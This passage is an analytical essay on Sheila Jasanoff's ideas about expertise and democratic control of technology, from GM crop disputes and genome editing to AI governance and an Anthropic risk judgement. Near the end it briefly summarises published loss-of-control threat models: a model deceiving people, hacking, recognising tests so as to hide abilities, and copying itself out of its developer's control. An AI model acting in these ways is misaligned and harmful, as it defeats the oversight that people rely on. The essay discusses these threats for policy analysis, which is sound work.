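In the lecture, Jasanoff says the complaining countries had narrowed risk to a technical matter too early. She says a full judgement would have considered what happens when one way of life displaces another, such as when industrial agriculture developed for America's Great Plains replaces small organic farms. She had told Mother Jones much the same about the Luddites, the British weavers who broke mechanical looms. She thinks they and the activists who tore up GM crops were responding to a threat to their way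 of living. In her view, the change might be for better or worse, but it needed debate. But the five scholars could not simply tell the tribunal that forcing GM crops on Europeans was undemocratic, because they had to fit their argument to the wording of the trade agreements.

The brief did not noticeably affect the panel's ruling against Europe. *Epistemic Jurisdictions* attributes the defeat to procedural irregularity rather than inadequate science. That explanation fits the delay in approvals better than it fits the national bans, where the missing risk assessments counted against Europe.

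Years later the European Union let each member state decide whether its farmers could grow GM crops that the Union had authorised. Jasanoff says the EU had in effect adopted her principle of "epistemic subsidiarity", the freedom of a community to make technological choices that fit its own values and ways of life. Subsidiarity is the European principle of taking decisions at the lowest level that can handle them. In *Epistemic Subsidiarity* (2013), she wanted countries to respect how another country governs risk as well as what it decides.

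Her reading of the European rule is generous. The 2015 directive keeps safety assessment at the European level. A state that refuses a crop can cite its farm policy or land use, but not reasons that conflict with the environmental assessment. Jasanoff got the outcome she wanted, but the directive preserves the separation of scientific assessment from political choice that the brief had attacked.

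Governments can also use "values" as cover for protecting their own farmers from competition. Winickoff, Jasanoff and colleagues' *Adjudicating the GM Food Wars* (2005), the journal version of the brief, admits this danger and proposes that judges look for protectionism and allow only regulations that are transparent and accountable. That would catch a government that hides its motives, but it would work less well against a public that openly prefers local farmers.

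### Who should ask the questions

Jasanoff's broader argument about democracy goes back to a debate of the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann described the public as a passive mass, easily misled by propaganda and unable to understand the problems of the day, so he wanted experts to manage those problems. The philosopher John Dewey agreed that American democracy was in poor shape but rejected Lippmann's solution. He thought the purpose of democracy was to let people shape their own futures, which they could do only by taking part.

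Jasanoff concedes that Lippmann seems to have won. Food, finance and medicine now depend on systems that hardly anyone understands, and few citizens could design a vaccine or price a tonne of carbon. She wants citizens to decide what the important problems are, and accuses politicians of asking experts for the right answers first. She thinks democracies are well equipped to settle questions such as whether a country should develop self-driving cars or improve its ageing public transport, and whether it should pay for biologically enhanced soldiers or for research into peace.

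This division of labour fits awkwardly with *The Fifth Branch*. If experts go on making value judgements while they work, citizens can't set the question and then go home. Jasanoff's seven questions for judging expert claims give them something to do afterwards. In the wording she gave Farrar in 2026, they come to this:

1. Who set the question for the experts?
2. Who claims to be an expert?
3. On what authority?
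4. Using what evidence?
5. Who oversees or criticises the work?
6. What chance do people have to put an opposing view?
7. How do people settle disagreements?

In 2022 she offered a similar list as an alternative to filtering false statements out of public debate. By 2026 she was also recommending it for finding the right balance between an experts-only process and an open referendum.

The questions apply to her own side too. Sudall complains that STS scholars doubt everyone else's impartial authority without justifying their own. Jasanoff herself calls the scholars who wrote the crops brief "self-appointed", and no European farmer had chosen them. They could answer by pointing to their research and their experience advising governments, as other experts do.

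### Where expertise stops

Collins and Evans, two sociologists who shared much of Jasanoff's outlook, thought their field had gone too far. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they agreed that certified experts should not decide technical matters alone. But they asked where participation should stop if scientists have no special access to the truth, which they called the "Problem of Extension". Politicians usually have to act before scientists agree, so they need some basis for choosing whose advice to take.

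Collins and Evans wanted that basis to be experience. They disliked the phrase "lay expertise" because a person with specialist knowledge and no certificate is still an expert. One of their examples was the sheep farmers of Cumbria in northern England. Brian Wynne, who later co-wrote the crops brief, had studied them. When fallout from Chernobyl reached their land, the farmers knew things about their flocks and pastures that government scientists didn't. Collins and Evans would include such people in the technical discussion but not treat the whole public as experts. They based other citizens' claim to a say on political rights, which they wanted to keep separate from expertise.

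In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff (2003) replied to Collins and Evans that they had taken the technical question as given. She argued that public participation lets people challenge how a problem is framed, as well as contribute knowledge. She also held that who counts as an expert depends on a country's institutions and political culture.

Jasanoff did not think more participation was always better. In *Technologies of Humility*, published the same year, she warned that citizens may lack the time or knowledge to use formal procedures, and that openness can make a controversy worse. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby added a clause to a spending bill requiring the release of data from publicly funded research. He wanted the data behind a Harvard study that supported strict limits on air pollution. Jasanoff saw that this kind of participation could be used to attack science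 on political grounds.

Jasanoff's position is closer to Collins and Evans's than it sounds. The grain-elevator operator in *The Ethics of Invention* is exactly what Collins and Evans call an experience-based expert, and Goñi complains that Jasanoff defends citizens mainly as suppliers of evidence. Jasanoff and Collins and Evans disagree about people with no relevant experience, and their disagreement depends on whether a technical question can be separated from the choice of which question to ask. The question of whether a vaccine prevents measles can be separated fairly well, but the question of whether GM maize is safe can't be until someone says for whom and compared with what. Collins and Evans were right to want a limit on who takes part in technical decisions, because Jasanoff offers no general rule for telling such questions apart, and without one a campaigner can always claim that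 a settled factual matter is really about framing.

### Lay fears

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries instead that ordinary people misjudge risks in predictable ways. They fear what they can easily picture, and when an outcome is frightening enough they pay little attention to how unlikely it is. A government that follows their fears may spend heavily on small dangers and neglect large ones. He therefore wants specialists to weigh costs and benefits.

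In the Holberg Lecture, Jasanoff groups Sunstein with Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler, and mocks the idea that superior experts should "nudge" everyone else towards sensible choices. She considers it a modern version of Lippmann's argument. She also doubts that ignorance explains political failure. She says the US Congress was stuck on climate change in 2022 because a senator from a coal state was blocking action, and that its members knew how to follow science when they wanted to. In the Harvard Kennedy School podcast *Between Blind Faith and Denial*, she adds that people learn quickly when they have a reason to. Cancer patients who get different advice from two leading Boston hospitals, for example, learn to ask sophisticated questions about it.

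None of this shows that people are good at judging probabilities. A cancer patient has a powerful reason to study one disease, but nobody has such a reason to study every chemical and power station. Asking questions instead of answering them doesn't avoid the problem either. Jasanoff asks, for example, whether to halt experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and anyone who badly misjudges the chance of a laboratory leak will probably answer wrongly.

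Jasanoff has a better reply in the crops brief, which she wrote with Busch and colleagues. They cite a United Nations expert panel that contrasted seeking the best overall balance of harm and benefit with checking whether the people who bear a risk have knowingly accepted it. Someone who skis every winter may object to a much smaller risk from a factory that never consulted them, even if they have judged the odds correctly.

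### When the public is wrong or divided

Jasanoff says much less about what to do when citizens disagree. Epistemic subsidiarity helps if the disagreement follows national borders. Within a country it can't satisfy everyone because, according to the brief, unrestricted GM planting may rule out organic farming in the same region. A national ban protects the organic farmer by overruling the neighbour who wants to plant GM maize, and the principle provides no way to decide which of them speaks for the community. The last of the seven questions is about how people settle disagreements, but Jasanoff doesn't say how they should.

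She seems to rely on ordinary democratic institutions. In the podcast she describes scientific advice as political delegation, in which citizens lend power to experts and should check how they use it. Goñi reads her as treating law as the main means of control. Presumably a legislature votes and the courts review its decisions. That is a sensible way for a divided public to decide, but a majority can still be wrong about the facts.

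The pandemic shows how much harm mistakes can do. In early 2021 Jasanoff put deaths from Covid-19 at more than 1,600 per million people in the United States and fewer than 0.5 per million in Taiwan. She blames the American failure partly on a search for technical cures that neglected social conditions. But Taiwan had closed its borders on hearing rumours of a disease in Wuhan, which can't have left much time for public deliberation.

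An essay reposted by AIDSTruth calls for a "third wave" like the one Collins and Evans proposed, and it describes a harder case. At the start of the century, President Thabo Mbeki's policies denied antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women with HIV in South Africa, and some people welcomed this as a blow against Western imperialism. An elected government was rejecting outside expertise, and its defenders could have appealed to something like epistemic subsidiarity. Asking Jasanoff's questions about evidence and criticism would have weakened Mbeki's case, but it would not have obtained the drugs. Patients and activists took the government to the Constitutional Court, relying on a constitutional right to health care and on medical evidence that nevirapine worked. In 2002 the court ordered the government to make the drug available.

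## What she has said about AI, and how well it holds

Jasanoff has made few statements about AI. The *Media* page of her website lists 24 public lectures, only one of which has AI in its title. She mostly applies her existing views on technology to AI, and some of her arguments that bear most closely on it are about other subjects.

### Her remarks from 2022 to 2024

In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared, Jasanoff took questions from alumni and friends on a Harvard Kennedy School conference call. One asked what hope remained for human agency when everyone depends on digital systems that nobody understands. She took the pessimism seriously, comparing the internet to CFCs, which also seemed safe until the damage came to light. She complained that donors give half a billion dollars to study artificial intelligence and very little to the humanities. She said "non-artificial intelligence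 needs a lot more attention" before society commits itself to AI. Asked about the race for technological dominance, she replied that horses race in blinders, and that a country's security also depends on how well it governs itself and adapts.

In the Holberg Lecture a month later, Jasanoff included AI among the choices she wanted citizens to make. She asked whether engineers should design AI and facial recognition so that devices track people's movements more accurately, or whether people should give up some machine intelligence to regain "space for individual growth and autonomy". The alternatives are a little forced, since a watch that calls for help when an old man falls has to track him well. Still, answering her question requires saying what the accuracy is for. One reason she gave for wondering whether self-rule is still possible was that "machines have begun to outthink us". She said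 this only in passing, but it suggests that she did not consider AI mere hype.

Her fullest comments date from April 2024, in Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?*, a podcast with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the statistician Susan Murphy. After decades of studying risk, she was struck by how "inexplicit" the threat from AI was, while the promises were specific. She said journalists and novelists linked AI to extinction but seldom explained how one would lead to the other. She asked whether they imagined AIs taking control of nuclear arsenals or displacing people's capacity to think.

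She objected to vagueness but did not deny the danger. In the same conversation she predicted "bad surprises" as well as good ones, and said it was a real question whether the whole world could be sleepwalking. She also did not think Americans were too frightened, saying that talk of promise tends to drown out talk of fear in a country proud of taking risks.

Jasanoff argues that money goes to what a technology promises, so society pays for the accelerator and neglects the brakes. It also chronically fails to pay anyone to watch what the technology is doing. She gave the example of nuclear weapons plants, where serious spending on waste came long after spending on production, and only after disasters. Wattenberg thought the comparison was too narrow, because a safe driver also needs a clear windscreen, a speedometer and an airbag. His own research tries to find out what goes on inside neural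 networks. Jasanoff didn't disagree, but she wanted to know who would be responsible for watching.

She was more sceptical of ethics courses for computer scientists, which Murphy and Wattenberg both praised. She recalled a meeting about the ethics of nanotechnology at which someone asked whether bioethics had ever told researchers to stop, and nobody could think of a case. Jasanoff concluded that ethics comes too late if it starts from what a technology can do and then looks for problems. She would start by asking what a good society needs. But Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, which Warnock's committee drew up, is such a case. It fits her argument in another way, because Parliament made it law, and she told Murphy and Wattenberg that regulation is itself "a profoundly ethical act".

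Her last advice to listeners was to play with AI while asking who designed it, who owns it, who records what they type, and who will gain or lose. Wattenberg had mentioned a study in which ChatGPT helped less-skilled workers more than skilled ones, which might reduce inequality. Jasanoff asked whether employers might instead use it to replace the less skilled. Machine looms had displaced the workers at the bottom, and centuries later only the rich can afford hand-woven silk. Either outcome could happen, and a study of task performance can't show which will, because that depends on what employers do next.

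### Companies that govern

The one lecture with AI in its title is "Constitutions 2.0: Self, Sovereignty, and Scale in the Age of AI", which Jasanoff gave in Johannesburg on 1 November 2023, according to Wits University's *The South Africa Conversations, 2023* (2023). The announcement, Holberg Prize's *Constitutions 2.0*, describes a conflict between the "originators" of digital technology and its "subjects", the people who live with it. The two groups often live in different countries, so Jasanoff called for constitutional thinking that crosses borders and for other ideas of progress, especially from the Global South.

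She uses "constitution" to mean, roughly, the arrangement that settles who may govern whom and how the governed can hold their rulers to account. Her older premise is that technology governs people much as law does, and in the 2022 call she added that people have handed power to technological systems almost without noticing. Websites, for instance, collect visitors' data unless the visitors object. (European law requires consent first, so this describes American practice better.) She thinks democracy needs citizens whose minds are not transparent to others, and she praised the US Supreme Court for requiring police to get a warrant before searching a phone, because people now keep part of their inner life there. She was speaking of phones, but the issue is more acute when someone confides in a chatbot.

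Rulers of this kind would matter less if legislatures controlled them. Jasanoff (2025), in *Sovereigns and subjects in the digital age*, recalls John Perry Barlow's 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which told governments that they had no sovereignty online. Barlow expected users to govern themselves. Instead, her abstract in Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Research Workshop* says, the wealth and the data went to a few "data oligarchs who are not accountable to the people". She describes Facebook's encounters with Congress, where critics argued for stricter regulation on three grounds: privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and the health and safety of children. All three arguments failed, which she blames on lawmakers' unwillingness to restrain the main source of American growth.

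The chapter is about platforms, not AI. Its reasoning would apply to an AI company if legislators depended on AI for growth in the same way, and if the company's product shaped people's lives without their agreement. The second condition is easy to meet. Someone who dislikes Facebook can close the account, though they lose something by doing so, but a job applicant can't opt out of the AI that an employer uses to sort applications.

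Jasanoff took the argument further in her Clarendon Law Lectures at Oxford in November 2025, on "Science, Technology and the Constitution of Modernity" (Oxford Faculty of Law, *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, 2025). The first lecture dealt with truth and expertise, the second with time and responsibility, and the third with how law defines a human subject, including what the law should protect from "intrusion and extraction" in the digital world. In an accompanying interview, Oxford Law Blogs' *[PODCAST] Science, Technology and the Law* (2026), she argued that the political theories behind the legal protection of inventions serve neither science nor society well. That bears on her question about who owns AI, because the state grants companies their exclusive rights.

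The boldest version of her argument appears in the American Philosophical Society's *A Constitution for the 21st Century* (2026), which announces a lecture she was to give in Philadelphia on 29 October 2026. The announcement covers technologies for managing data, genes and climate, but does not name AI. According to it, decisions about using these technologies fall largely outside democratic processes, and science and technology "have supplanted democracy in ordering our lives".

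Jasanoff's own comparisons show that "supplanted" is too strong. In the Holberg Lecture she pointed out that European law created new privacy rules, including a right to be forgotten, while American law did not. The same companies operated in both places. If Congress failed to restrain Facebook because it valued growth more, then an elected body made a choice, perhaps a bad one, and a different Congress could reverse it. This objection does not undermine her narrower claim that companies make decisions that govern people, and that in the United States the people affected have had few ways to hold them accountable.

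### The Global Observatory for Genome Editing

Jasanoff has built one institution to do what she recommends, though for biology rather than AI. In 2015 national science academies began holding international summits on editing human genes. She thought scientists should not govern the frontiers of their own technology, and in 2020 she and her colleagues set up the Global Observatory for Genome Editing. In *Ethics First*, Jasanoff (2020) wanted it to move debate from the safe use of a technology to the ideas of human flourishing that should guide it. Participants at its meetings also questioned the usual practice of accepting the science as given and bringing in values afterwards. A meeting in Bangalore, described in the Harvard STS Program's *Editorial Discretion* (2024), started from the premise that culture guides science everywhere, including in rich countries.

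The Observatory held its own summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 21–23 May 2025. According to the Harvard STS Program's *2025 Newsletter* (2025), its 11 panels had more than 45 speakers, including people from religious bodies, disability groups and public health. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that took part, wrote in *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* that the academies' three summits had concentrated on technical matters, while scientific presentations were a minority at this one.

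At the end the organisers called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025) lists four principles for writing it:

1. Begin with human dignity and the common good.
2. Reconsider how innovation is organised and who gets its benefits and risks.
3. Widen the range of questions for debate.
4. Rethink the limits of research.

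In a longer statement, *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), Jasanoff and the rest of the organising committee call for a "new social compact" that would make science and technology accountable for how they shape the meaning of human life.

All four principles make sense for AI. A forum could discuss what schools are for before discussing which chatbot to use in them, and could invite teachers and pupils as well as engineers. AI companies should not pay for a debate about their own limits, so the forum could seek funding from outside the industry, as the Observatory did from the John Templeton Foundation and the McQuillan Institute.

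But heritable gene editing differs from AI in ways that make the Observatory's job easier. Gene editing of this kind is a distinct act carried out on an embryo, and many countries already prohibit it, so people can spend five years discussing whether to allow it while the prohibition holds. AI is already in general use, and the same model can write a school essay and search for a software flaw, so there is no single act to prohibit.

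The worries about genome editing and AI also differ. The abstract of Harvard STS Program's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing International Summit* (2025) says that people once feared dangerous organisms would escape from laboratories, but that crossing moral boundaries is now the more urgent concern. With AI, the older kind of worry is still pressing. A charter on dignity would do little to help determine whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

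The Observatory also had no power to bind anyone. It completed its final year in 2025 with a call for a charter, which someone still has to write and persuade governments to adopt. Its organisers chose whom to invite, and although this broadened the discussion, it did not make the guests anyone's representatives.

### Her seven questions and one AI decision

Jasanoff's seven questions for judging expert claims are easier to apply to AI. To take an example that is not hers, in November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two risk thresholds for biology. The lower threshold concerns help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one concerns help with new types.

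Anthropic set the question when it wrote the thresholds, which concern what a model can do. Nobody asked the experts to decide whether a company should be building models that come near such a threshold, or for whose benefit. Anthropic also answered the question it had set, so the answer's authority comes partly from the knowledge of the company's specialists and partly from the company's ownership of the model.

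The evidence comes largely from tests of the model's abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the AI companies closely, agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. His objection is useful because he questions the method even though he accepts this result.

Anthropic does better on oversight than it would have a few months earlier. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. It compared the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, since bank examiners have the state's authority, while METR has access because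 Anthropic granted it. Having evaluators inside the company also doesn't mean that they checked this particular judgement.

Anyone can publish an opposing view, as Mowshowitz did. But a company doesn't have to respond to it, whereas an American agency that makes a rule has to respond to significant public comments. If METR and Anthropic disagreed, METR could say so publicly, but Anthropic would still decide what to release unless a government intervened.

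The decision holds up fairly well on evidence and criticism, but badly on who set the question and who settles a dispute. None of this suggests that Anthropic got the biology wrong. Disclosure also poses a problem here that it seldom did in Jasanoff's chemical cases. A regulator can publish a study of rats, but publishing every detail of a weapons test might help someone make the weapon. Outsiders with access can check the details in private, and the public could still debate where the threshold lies and who ought to set it, since neither is secret.

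### Have the threats become specific?

Jasanoff's complaint about vague talk of extinction was fair to the films and headlines of 2024, but less fair to the specialists. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already broken one argument for catastrophe into six premises and given each a probability.

Her complaint would be wrong if repeated today without qualification, because much more has been published since. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, described two ways of losing control in its first edition, in January 2025. People might hand over so many decisions that nobody really oversees the systems any more, or a system might try to escape oversight. The first is close to a pathway Jasanoff had guessed at, in which AI displaces human thinking. For the second,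 the report named abilities a system would need, such as deceiving people and hacking computers. The 2026 edition added that models had more often learned to tell a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic's reports on sabotage, which began in 2025, examine particular routes to harm, including a model copying itself out of the company's control.

She could reply that these documents explain how a model might evade its overseers but are much less specific about who would suffer first, who would be responsible and who would have agreed to the risk. Her technologies of humility raise those questions, and a more detailed account of hacking does not address them.

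Jasanoff has long criticised risk assessors for preferring harms they can specify, so it is odd for her to fault people for fearing something they can't describe in detail. Wattenberg made this point gently in the podcast, saying that people could see that early steam engines exploded but could hardly have foreseen that industrialisation would lead to nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer. Her position is consistent if she was asking for equal treatment, so that a company that describes its cures in detail has to take as much care over its dangers. On that reading, a vague fear is a reason to fund monitoring, which she recommended.

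### Can deliberation keep pace?

The Observatory took five years to call for a charter. Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and introduced Mythos 5.2 in November. If a citizens' forum began with one model and worked at the Observatory's pace, that model would be obsolete by the time the forum reported.

Jasanoff's answer, in the second Clarendon lecture, is to attack the idea of "law lag", the belief that law can't keep up with technology, so scientists and companies should regulate themselves. She argues that law has been involved from the start. In her account, it absorbs ideas of progress and uses them to justify deferring to innovators. It can also stretch or compress time, for example by deciding whether children can sue now over the climate they will live in later. Asked about AI and gene editing in 2026, she told Farrar that it is "never too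 late" to think about the direction of change. She said things seem too fast partly because societies have put innovation ahead of the greater good.

A few months before the Oxford lectures, however, she said at the Observatory's summit that biotechnology's tools "are advancing faster than the conversations we need to have". She does, then, accept that there is a gap. The two statements are still compatible, because conversation can fall behind even if no law of nature requires it to, and a gap doesn't entitle companies to govern themselves.

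The best argument for Jasanoff's approach is that many of her questions, such as who owns a system and who loses work to it, don't change with each model. Specialists can test new models quickly while the public debates more slowly what the tests should protect. This works only if the public's conclusions can bind companies, and if the companies haven't already made the decision irreversible. Gene editing has prohibitions that allow time for debate. For AI, somebody would have to create them across countries that suspect one another of racing ahead. Jasanoff is right that the image of a race hides other goals, but a government that recognizes those goals may still face a rival. She has called for constitutional thinking across borders without explaining how it would bring that rival to agree.

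### What the polls change

Polls from 2026 make it hard to defend a contrast between experts who worry about extinction and a public with more immediate concerns, such as work and who profits. Jasanoff's remarks invite that contrast, though she doesn't draw it in those words. Our World in Data reported that 73% of Americans in a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). AP-NORC found in October that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

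These figures would also count against her remark that promise drowns out fear in America, but only if she was describing what people think. She was talking about public discourse and where society puts its money, and a country can fear a technology while its investors pay for more of it. On that reading the polls support her, since most people want AI to slow down and have had little say in how fast it goes. As she told Farrar, having access to information doesn't give people influence.

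A poll is still a poor substitute for the debate Jasanoff wants. Someone who tells Quinnipiac they are "somewhat concerned" about human survival may worry far more about their job, and may never have heard of the pathways in Bengio's report. The 64% in AP-NORC's poll may also disagree about what they would give up for a slower pace. Jasanoff asked a similar question about machine intelligence in 2022.
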